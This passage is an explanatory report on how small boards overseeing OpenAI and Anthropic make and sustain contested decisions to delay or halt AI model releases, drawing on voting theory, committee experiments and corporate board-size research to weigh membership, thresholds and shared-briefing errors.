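# How small boards that oversee frontier AI reach and keep contested safety decisions

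## What are these boards, and what do they decide?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company releases a model, its staff run evaluations, which test whether the model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Executives normally decide what to do about the results. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a small group that does not manage the company day to day also has a say. This report calls such a group an *oversight body*, meaning that it has formal power to halt, delay or set conditions on what an AI developer does, or to choose the people who can. These bodies have between two and about a dozen members, most of whom have other jobs, and they publish almost nothing about how they vote.

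### One vote on one model

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in ten days. In the last round of evaluations, the model broke into a well-defended test network in three of twenty attempts. Some testers think the successes were luck and that real defenders would stop it. Others think a determined user could push the success rate much higher. Each month of delay would cost the company several hundred million dollars in sales, and the company might lose its lead over a rival. The question of whether to launch on schedule goes to a committee of five part-time members who have had the test report for four days.

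These boards face *contested safety decisions*. These are decisions to halt, delay or restrict a model when informed members disagree and someone powerful stands to lose a lot. Almost any board is adequate when everyone agrees or when no one loses anything by waiting. The board's design starts to matter when neither is true. The board can err by letting a dangerous model through (a *missed danger*) or by halting a safe one (a *false alarm*).

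The five members, from most to least cautious, are A, B, C, D and E. A and B want to delay the launch, D and E want to go ahead, and C is undecided. C is the *median member*, with as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Under *majority rule* a proposal passes with more than half of the votes, here three, so a motion to delay passes only if C joins A and B. C is therefore also the *pivotal member*, meaning that a change in C's vote would change the result.

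If the committee's charter instead requires two thirds of the votes, a proposal needs four of the five, since two thirds of five rounds up to four. This is a *supermajority rule*, which requires a stated share of the votes above half. A, B and C together are now one vote short, so D replaces C as the pivotal member. The *blocking minority*, the smallest group that can stop a proposal by refusing to support it, shrinks from three members to two. In general, if a body has *n* members and a proposal needs *k* votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1.

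Whether a high threshold helps the cautious or the hasty depends on the *default*, meaning what happens if the body makes no decision. If the launch goes ahead unless the committee stops it, the two-thirds rule lets D and E launch the model against the wishes of the other three. If nothing launches without the committee's approval, the same rule lets A and B block the launch.

Attendance can change the result too. The *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count. With a quorum of three, if A is travelling and B steps aside over a conflict of interest, C, D and E can decide alone. If only A is missing, the vote may split two against two. Someone, usually the chair or the chief executive, may then hold a *casting vote*, an extra vote that breaks a tie. Members who lose can register a *dissent*, a recorded vote against the adopted decision, or go along with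 it to present a united front.

Suppose C sides with caution and the committee votes three to two to delay the model. Reaching that decision doesn't ensure that it lasts. The committee can reverse a delay at any later meeting, whereas a launch puts the model in customers' hands by the next morning, and taking it back is difficult, or impossible if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the delay has a 90 percent chance of surviving each monthly review, and the reviews are independent, its chance of lasting six months is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Real reviews are not independent, since the same people face the same pressures each time, so the figure is only an illustration, but anyone who wants to end the delay still gets several chances to do so.

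They have several ways to try. C may reconsider after investors call. B may leave, and a successor may think more like D. *Turnover* is the rate at which members leave and are replaced. *Staggered terms* slow turnover by ending in different years, so that only part of the body can be replaced at once. Somebody outside the body may also hold an *override*, a power to cancel its decision, remove its members or change its rules.

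### OpenAI: a committee under a nonprofit board

The real body closest to this imagined committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members: Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on the evaluations for each major release. The committee, "along with the full board", has authority to delay the release until safety concerns are resolved. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee can delay a release alone or needs the board's support.

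Paul Christiano became a member in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and was one of the first five trustees of the Anthropic trust described below. The committee has five members if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment named only Kolter as a fellow member. According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that tests frontier models. The recusal almost certainly applies to his work there and not to the committee, where it would leave him very little to do.

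Christiano probably sits near the cautious end of the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Under majority rule, however, a very cautious member's vote counts no more than a mildly cautious member's, so through voting alone his appointment can only change who the median member is.

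The committee sits below the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors as of June 2026: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. In July the company added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took this as preparation for a stock market listing. With Christiano, the Foundation board has eleven directors, if nobody has left. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, although Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Foundation's right to remove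 them is not exclusive.

The two boards have nearly the same members. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the Group's meetings as non-voting observers. By the same count, the other nine Foundation directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. On a committee of five, three members would sit on both boards, so the two who answer only to the nonprofit could not pass a motion alone under majority rule. The Foundation also has money at stake. It held 26 percent of OpenAI Group when the company restructured in October 2025, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a long delay to an important model could shrink its endowment.

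However, the Group's directors have a legal duty to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This was one of the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of OpenAI's first year under the new structure. Another condition gives the committee power to require safeguards, up to halting a release. Not For Private Gain describes this as an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

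A deadlocked committee blocks a launch if its approval is required, but not if it only has the authority to delay. OpenAI has not published the contract language or board resolution that would show which power the committee has, nor has it defined which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Still, Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice.

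### Anthropic: a board, and a trust that fills most of it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. It elects directors, who oversee the company, but does not vote on models itself. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it wrote that it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. Because the trust would elect most of the directors, it was to influence releases through their incentives.

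Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation as of early October 2026, the trust elects four of the directors. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. The certificate gives the chief executive the casting vote in a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest.

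Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, which introduced new classes of shares (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining three seats, so the founders can fill them whatever other stockholders want, and people who buy shares on the open market cannot win any seat. This protects a cautious board from impatient investors, but not from the founders if they are impatient.

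A safety and risk committee sits below the full board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, names its members as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, but doesn't describe what they can decide. In a body of two, a majority requires both members, so either can block a decision. The report also describes a plan to divide the board into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' special stock is gone.

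The trust has five seats. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it for an executive job at Anthropic. On appointing Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no shares in the company, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI.

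Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Trustees may ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse on grounds such as customer confidentiality or clearly unreasonable expense. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which is an override in the sense above. The lawyers do not say how many votes the trustees need to elect or remove a director, and the trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026.

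Accounts of the trust's reach differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The 2023 design gave it the weaker right to advance notice of certain major actions, and loops presumes the notice is meant to let the trust act through the directors it elects. On that reading, the trust would have to persuade or replace its directors before launch day to stop a launch.

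### What the companies have published

| Body | Seats | Who picks the members | Published voting rule | Power | If it takes no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Probably 5 | Presumably the Foundation board, from its own directors | Unpublished | Delay or halt a release; require safeguards | Unclear: the launch waits if it needs approval, and otherwise goes ahead |
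| OpenAI Foundation board | Probably 11 | Presumably the sitting directors | Unpublished | Appoints and can replace OpenAI Group's directors; shares oversight of launches | The Group's directors stay in place |
| Anthropic board | 7, one empty in October 2026 | Trust: 4. Stockholders: 3, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders' company | Chief executive breaks ties (certificate of October 2026) | General control of the company, releases included | Management carries on, presumably with the launch |
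| Anthropic safety and risk committee | 2 in October 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5, one empty in October 2026 | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Not public in October 2026 | Elects and removes 4 directors; receives notice of certain actions | Sitting directors stay, and an empty seat stays empty |

Delaware law sets some default rules for Anthropic's board. Unless a company's own documents say otherwise, a majority of the seats is a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can make a decision. Under these rules, a board of seven can meet with four directors, and three of those four can bind the company.

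*How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) offers a useful checklist of five design choices for such bodies: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and what resources it has. The paper discusses how the options for each choice affect risk, but does not recommend one model for every company. OpenAI and Anthropic have been fairly open about legal form and membership, but much less so about responsibilities. Very little is public about voting rules and resources, which matter a lot once members disagree.

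The other large developers have even less oversight of this kind. Google DeepMind has described councils of its own staff that review models. Meta's and Microsoft's 2025 safety frameworks left release decisions to senior executives, and xAI has published a risk framework but announced no independent body to enforce it. Meta's Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models. The board of directors of each company, or of its parent, could legally order a halt, as any company's board could, but no company has publicly given a separate group a mandate to do so.

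California came close to creating a public board with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the state government. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state senate, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers would have appointed two each. Anyone could have read in the statute who appointed whom, which is not possible with the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements. The bill reserved seats for people from the AI industry and the open-source community and for experts on weapons and cybersecurity, among others. The board would have approved regulations before they took effect, such as the definition of covered models and the requirements for audits, but it would not have voted on individual releases. Without the board's approval, the old rules would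 have stayed in force.

### Why look at central banks and company boards?

AI boards have made decisions for only a few years, mostly in confidence, so their record teaches little about how small boards work. Monetary policy committees, which set interest rates at central banks, have a far better record. The Bank of England's committee has nine members and the Federal Reserve's has twelve voting members. Each normally meets eight times a year and publishes how each member voted. Bernanke has now sat on both kinds of board, and their work is similar. A few experts interpret ambiguous data, decide how cautious to be, and vote under pressure from governments and markets.

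AI boards differ from central banks first in the feedback they get. A central bank sees inflation and employment figures every month and can correct a mistake by moving rates a quarter of a point at its next meeting. An AI board may never find out whether it was right. If a certain kind of model causes serious harm in one release out of 20, a board that wrongly approves one will see nothing go wrong 95 percent of the time. It would take 59 such releases for the chance of at least one case of serious harm to reach 95 percent. A rate-setting committee needs more than seven years to make 59 decisions, and an AI board may face only one that is contested. It is even harder to detect when a board has blocked a safe model, because the model is never released and so can't be observed in use. The best evidence would be a rival's release of a similar model.

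Central bank committees and AI boards also differ in their defaults and in their members' job security. If a rate-setting committee cannot agree, the interest rate stays where it is, which is seldom a disaster, but deadlock on an AI board may let a new model go out to hundreds of millions of people. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered fourteen-year terms, while Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms. So findings from central banks about how members argue, dissent and follow a chair should apply to AI boards better than findings about whether committees get the answer right, because the latter depend on learning from results.

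Company boards are closer in legal form. Anthropic's board is one, and OpenAI's committee answers to one. Researchers have studied thousands of them for the effects of size, independent directors and staggered terms. But they mostly measure success by profit or share price, and a justified halt to a valuable model would count as a failure on both. Company boards also rarely publish split votes, so this research shows more about which boards perform well for stockholders than about how divided boards decide. Voting theory helps somewhat with how divided boards decide, since counting votes works the same way in any boardroom. However, it takes members' preferences as given, and on the AI boards those are mostly guesswork.

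## Does a larger board decide better?

The usual argument for adding members to a board is that more people catch more mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument precise in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority rule between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that members' errors are independent, so one member's error makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting odd sizes only), and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

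### How much each extra member adds

Take three members who are each right 70 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three may be the one who errs. A majority is therefore right 78 percent of the time. For *n* members, the chance is

P(*n*) = the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

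where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. With *p* at 70 percent, a majority is right 84 percent of the time with five members, 87 percent with seven and 90 percent with nine.

The gains shrink because two newcomers can only change the result if the old members split by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side. When a board grows from three to five, the newcomers correct a wrong two-to-one decision in 9.3 percent of all decisions and overturn a right one in 4.0 percent, for a net gain of 5.3 points. In general, going from 2*m* − 1 to 2*m* + 1 members raises the chance of a right decision by (2*p* − 1) × C(2*m* − 1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ. This gain falls as the board grows because narrow splits become rarer. Adding just one member to an odd-sized board gains nothing if a coin toss settles ties, because the change is as likely to overturn a right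 decision as to correct a wrong one.

The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a large benefit justifies a small chance of catastrophe, and members who agree on every fact may still vote differently on it. Contested safety decisions usually involve both kinds of question, and extra members can make a board more accurate only about the factual kind.

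### Shared briefings and shared blind spots

On almost any real board, members' errors are not independent. Members can vote by secret ballot without ever speaking to one another and still make the same mistake because they have all read the same report. Shared concepts and methods have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the resulting correlation is usually positive, since one member's error is a sign that something misled everyone.

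AI boards are very vulnerable to this problem. Members of OpenAI's safety committee, for instance, learn about the evaluations from company leaders. If the evaluations miss something, all the members will probably miss it too.

Suppose a company's briefing is sound four times out of five. Each member is right 80 percent of the time after a sound briefing, but only 30 percent of the time after a misleading one. Each member is still right 70 percent of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, but the members now tend to be wrong together. These numbers are invented, but any shared source of error has the same effect.

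| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared briefing | Majority right when the shared briefing misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 16% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Expanding the board from three members to nine raises its accuracy by 12 points when members' errors are independent, but by only 4 when they share a briefing. With the shared briefing, no board in this example gets above 81 percent, however large it is. When the briefing misleads, a larger board does worse, because a majority vote amplifies the members' lean toward the wrong answer.

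A high average accuracy can hide the same amplification. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that each member correctly clears a safe model 90 percent of the time but recognises a dangerous one only 40 percent of the time, because the tests seldom reveal the danger. Each member is then right 87.5 percent of the time overall. If members err independently within each kind of case, a board of nine is right 96 percent of the time, because it raises fewer false alarms about safe models. But it catches a dangerous model only 27 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single member.

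The theorem's independence assumption is easier to defend if it applies only once everything the members share is held fixed. But some of those fixed situations are misleading, and in them members do worse than a coin toss. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It proposes a weaker premise, that a member's chance of being right is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. This premise supports the claim that larger groups tend to do better, but not that very large groups are infallible.

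### Who does the reading?

Condorcet took members' knowledge as given. On a part-time board, members choose how many hours to spend on a test report, and this creates a free-rider problem because everyone benefits if one of them reads it carefully. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, concludes that members gather less information than would be best for the group. The temptation to leave the reading to others grows with the size of the board, since each member's vote is less likely to decide the outcome.

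Kaushik Mukhopadhaya (2003) showed that free-riding can make a larger jury less accurate than a smaller one. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, reworked his model with a numerical example. Both verdicts are equally likely to be correct at the outset. An attentive juror gets a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, but the effort of being attentive offsets a tenth of the value of a correct verdict. Inattentive jurors abstain.

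One attentive juror raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50 to 75 percent, which is well worth the effort. A second adds nothing, because the two either agree or toss a coin. A third adds 9.4 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 needed to justify the effort. So no juror wants to do the reading if another is sure to do it.

If the jurors cannot settle who does the work, each reads with a probability given by the model's equations. A lone juror always reads and is right 75 percent of the time. With three jurors, each reads 42 percent of the time and the jury is right 71 percent of the time. With nine, each reads only 13 percent of the time, the jury is right 69 percent of the time, and in more than a quarter of cases nobody has read anything. These figures assume that a jury in which nobody reads guesses and is right half the time. Mukhopadhaya assumed instead that such a jury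 gets no value from its verdict, and on that assumption three is the most accurate size in this example.

The model also has equilibria in which only a few jurors do any work. Accuracy then depends only on those jurors, and the idle ones do not reduce it. A board could try to arrange this by requiring one or two named members to master the evaluations for each release, though their colleagues would have to trust them.

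Other theorists find free-riding less damaging. In Koriyama and Szentes (2009), *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, members decide whether to make the effort to gather information, then make the best decision it allows. There is a best committee size, but any larger committee, however large, uses information more efficiently than one that is two members too small. If the ideal were seven, a board of 15 would be a smaller mistake than a board of five. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* also lets members choose how much to learn. Each member learns less on a larger committee, but the total can still rise. In the experiments in *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice*, people free-rode less than standard theory predicts. They were better informed, and their groups made better decisions as a result. Directors also have legal duties and reputations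 to protect, so they probably read more than the jurors in the example.

None of these models includes the company, which wants the launch and supplies most of an AI board's evidence. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) studies a committee in this position. A lobbyist who always wants approval designs a test at no cost and must reveal the result. Members can then pay to learn more in private before they vote. They all want to approve good proposals and block bad ones, but some need more convincing. Akkar proves that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone.

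The reason is that the lobbyist has to satisfy the most demanding member. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and that member will approve it without further inquiry at 90 percent confidence. The company's best plan is a test that every safe model and one in six dangerous models would pass, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6) = 0.9. If 75 percent confidence were enough, the company could use a weaker test that half of the dangerous models would pass. In this setting, adding members helps only if one of them is harder to satisfy than everyone already on the board. The result depends on the company revealing whatever the test finds. A developer that can run ten tests and present only the best three is in a much stronger position than Akkar's lobbyist.

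Larger boards also need more time. Five members form ten pairs that may need to resolve a disagreement, while eleven form 55. If a two-hour meeting is split equally, each of five members can speak for 24 minutes, and each of eleven for about 11. The extra time may matter more to a board with four days to absorb a test report than to one that meets monthly on a familiar subject.

### Experiments with student committees

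Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, left its rate-setting committee convinced that groups are slow to act. Blinder and Morgan tested this in two experiments, reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000; journal version 2005). In each experiment, 20 groups of five people, mostly Princeton undergraduates, played the same game individually and as a group.

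In one game, students drew balls from an electronic urn that started out half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70–30 in favour of one colour, and the students had to guess which. They lost a point for each draw they waited after the change, and 60 points for a wrong guess. Individuals guessed right 84.3 percent of the time and groups 89.3 percent. In the other game, students set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5 percent and inflation at 2 percent. A lasting shock arrived at a random moment, hidden among temporary ones. Individuals' first rate change was in the right direction 84.3 percent of the time here too, and groups' first change was right 90.5 percent of the time.

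These gains are much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. Five people who are each right 84.3 percent of the time, with independent errors, would produce a correct majority 97 percent of the time. The groups probably fell short because all five students watched the same screen, so an unlucky run of draws misled them all at once. Some of the gain in the urn game also came from practice. The gain falls from 5.0 points to 2.9 when Blinder and Morgan drop the first ten rounds of each stage.

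Groups and individuals used about the same amount of information before deciding. Groups needed 6.6 draws on average against 6.4, and 2.3 quarters against 2.45, and neither difference was statistically significant. Blinder and Morgan used this as their measure of speed, but they were quite certain that the groups took longer by the clock. The extra time hardly matters to a central bank that gets new data once a month, but it could matter a lot to an AI board if a launch will go ahead in ten days unless the board acts.

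Three researchers at the Bank of England ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005, *Committees Versus Individuals*). The students formed 34 committees of five. Members voted on separate computers, and the median vote set the interest rate. Committees scored 68 points on average and individuals 41. A near-optimal formula based on how the simulated economy worked scored 85.

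Part of this improvement came from cancelling out bad players. Some individuals had rounds with scores far below zero, while only one committee round ended below zero, and only slightly. The rest seems to have come from watching how the others voted. Committees that could discuss their votes scored 67 and those that could not scored 69, a gap small enough to be chance. Lombardelli and colleagues warn that discussion is probably worth more in real policymaking, which is far more complicated. For an AI board, the most valuable result may be the protection against individual members' disastrous judgments, although this would not help if a misleading briefing led most members to the same mistake.

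All of these committees had five members, so their results show that groups beat individuals but not which group size is best. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) compared 21 groups of four with 21 groups of eight, using 252 students at Berkeley. Groups of both sizes clearly beat individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1. The groups of eight outscored the groups of four by 2.3 points, but adjusting for how well members had played alone cut the gap to 1.3. Adjusting also for each group's best player cut it to about 1.0, which was no longer statistically significant.

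The groups of eight were no faster than the groups of four, and no more accurate about the direction of the first move. Their small advantage seems to have come from changing the interest rate less often, since each change lowered their score. They made about 0.27 fewer changes per game, out of roughly 2.25. Blinder and Morgan suggest that the best size may lie between four and eight, so that both missed it by similar amounts, or that four and eight are too close together to show much difference.

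Blinder and Morgan also gave half of the groups a leader, the student who had scored highest alone. The leader announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than those without a leader, whatever their size. Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that a 90-minute session gives a leader little chance to lead, so the result is weak evidence about a chair who sets the agenda and has known the other members for years.

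The students differed from AI board members in several ways that affect how much a larger group helps. They were given all of the data, so nobody could leave the reading to others, which probably made large groups look better than they would in practice. They also all did the same job. On a real board, one member may understand computer security and another biological weapons, in which case adding members keeps helping up to a larger size. Every student in a group also wanted the same score, and none stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the group decided to wait.

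### Central banks and companies

Evidence from real boards is less clear. In 2006 Anne Sibert, an economist who studied how central banks decide by committee, judged five members to be the best size. Most central banks have somewhat larger committees. Blinder and Morgan cite a 2007 survey by Erhart and Vasquez-Paz, which found that both the average and the median size of rate-setting committees were about seven. The committees ranged from three members to 21, and odd numbers were far more common than even ones. These sizes are weak evidence of what works best, because a country may add seats to represent its regions or to reward allies, and neither has much to do with accuracy.

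Researchers have studied company boards for longer, and have mostly found that companies with larger boards perform worse. The usual starting point is David Yermack's 1996 study of American companies. Studies in Finland, Switzerland, Britain and elsewhere found the same pattern. Others found no clear relationship, and studies of American banks and Australian companies found that those with larger boards performed better.

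These correlations are hard to interpret because companies choose the size of their own boards. A company in trouble may add directors to help it recover, in which case poor results cause the large board. A complex company may need more directors to understand its different businesses, and may also earn more or less than a simple one for reasons unrelated to its board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), among others, trace board size to such differences between companies. AI developers choose their boards for similar reasons. If OpenAI's decisions got better or worse after the two bankers joined its boards, preparations for a stock market listing would be as plausible a cause as the extra seats.

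In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) use German law to avoid much of this problem. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Since 1976, companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany have needed at least 12 supervisory directors, and those with 10,000 to 20,000 have needed at least 16. Most companies near the 10,000-employee threshold have exactly the minimum, which suggests that those just above it would prefer a smaller board. A company with 10,100 employees should otherwise be much like one with 9,900, so a sudden difference in performance at the threshold probably comes from the four extra seats.

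The study compared companies on either side of the line between 1987 and 2016. Return on assets, which is annual profit as a share of everything the company owns, was 2 to 3 percentage points lower just above the line. Tobin's Q, roughly the company's market value divided by the value of its assets, was about 0.20 lower. Jenter and colleagues also found that when the law came in, return on assets at the companies it forced to have larger boards fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to similar companies below the line.

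This is the best evidence that a board can be too large, but the samples are small. The main comparison covers 67 companies, and the comparison around 1976 has 38 on each side. Companies might also keep their headcount under 10,000 to avoid a larger board, though Jenter and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

This result may not carry over to AI boards. Companies with larger boards had lower profit margins and made worse acquisitions, but a safety committee is not responsible for either. Of the outcomes studied, replacing the chief executive is the closest to standing up to management, and Jenter and colleagues found no sign that larger boards did it less often. The study therefore gives a reason to expect large boards to be worse at running a business, but not to expect them to be less willing to challenge management.

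### What sizes does the evidence support?

A board of five to nine members is defensible, but the evidence doesn't show which size in that range is best. Jury theory favours odd numbers, and five members provide most of the benefit of nine if they share their information. Blinder and Morgan compared groups of four and eight and found a difference of about one point in a hundred. Who sits on a board probably matters more than whether it has five members or seven.

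The evidence against leaving a decision to one person is stronger. In these experiments, with more than 600 students, groups of four, five and eight all beat individuals. The students were playing games with a known score, but the result held at three universities. A committee of two, like Anthropic's safety and risk committee, gets little of this benefit, because two equally able members who settle disagreements by a coin toss are exactly as accurate as one member alone.

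The upper limit on board size is much less certain. The German study compares boards of 12 and 16 seats, and the largest laboratory groups had eight members, so there is no good evidence on a board of about eleven, like the OpenAI Foundation's. A larger board may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as making it harder for outsiders to pressure the board.

For the bodies that already have five or seven members, adding seats looks like a poor way to improve judgment. In the shared-briefing example, going from five members to seven raises the board's accuracy from 79 to 80 percent. If the same five members had briefings that were sound 90 percent of the time instead of 80, they would be right 86 percent of the time. An outside evaluator who reports directly to the board would probably improve accuracy more than two additional directors who read the company's report.

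## How many votes should it take to halt a release?

If one worried member can halt a release, a board will miss few dangerous models but will also halt many safe ones. If every member must agree to a halt, the board will make the opposite errors. The best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. It also depends on how members vote once they know the rule, which is harder to predict.

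### Counting the errors

Take five members who each study a model and either flag it as dangerous or don't. Each member flags a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2, and their errors are independent. For now, members vote to halt exactly when they have flagged the model. If a halt takes *k* votes, the chance of a halt is

H(*k*) = the sum of C(5, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)⁵⁻ʲ over every *j* from *k* to 5,

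where *q* is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.2 for a safe one. With a threshold of two votes, it is quicker to start from 1 and subtract the chances of no flags and of exactly one. For a dangerous model this gives 1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or 97 percent.

| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Best threshold if a missed danger costs this many times as much as a false alarm |
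|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 275 to 2,560 |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 29 to 275 |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 3.2 to 29 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 0.34 to 3.2 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 0.04 to 0.34 |

The last column assumes that one model in 20 is dangerous, so that 1,000 models include 50 dangerous ones and 950 safe ones. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two halts 6.6 more of the dangerous models and 195 more of the safe ones. The change is worthwhile if a missed danger costs more than 195 ÷ 6.6, or about 29, false alarms. More generally, let *d* be the share of models that are dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The board should halt a model with *j* flags if

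*d* × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁵⁻ʲ × *M* > (1 − *d*) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁵⁻ʲ × *F*.

Each extra flag multiplies the left side, relative to the right, by (0.7 ÷ 0.2) × (0.8 ÷ 0.3), or 9.3. So the best threshold falls by one vote whenever the harm from a missed danger grows about ninefold relative to the harm from a false alarm. The same arithmetic supports a lower threshold for shorter halts. If three votes is right for a nine-month halt, about two is right for a one-month halt, provided a month is long enough to settle the question.

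In the launch example at the start, a month of delay cost the company several hundred million dollars. If a false alarm costs $500 million, two votes is the best threshold when a missed danger costs between about $15 billion and $137 billion on average. If that average exceeds about $1.3 trillion, the board should halt a model even if nobody flags it, because the evidence is too weak to justify the risk. Members who put the cost that high would benefit more from better tests than from a different voting rule.

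These ranges depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If one model in five were dangerous, two votes would become the best threshold once a missed danger was six times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody knows the true share, and members of an AI board may disagree about it as much as they disagree about how bad each error is. Whoever writes the threshold into a charter implicitly assumes an answer to both questions.

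Unequal thresholds are an old idea. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, needed a bare majority to acquit but a majority of two to convict, according to *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts. The paper explains that the standard theory recommends a simple count of votes because it assumes that judges err independently. Under that assumption, the number of votes to convict captures everything the votes can show about guilt.

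AI boards seldom meet that condition, and shared errors strengthen the case for a low threshold. Suppose a misleading briefing cuts each member's chance of flagging a dangerous model from 0.7 to 0.3. A board that needs three votes to halt a release would then stop only 16 percent of dangerous models, while a board that needs two would stop 47 percent.

### Voting against the evidence in hand

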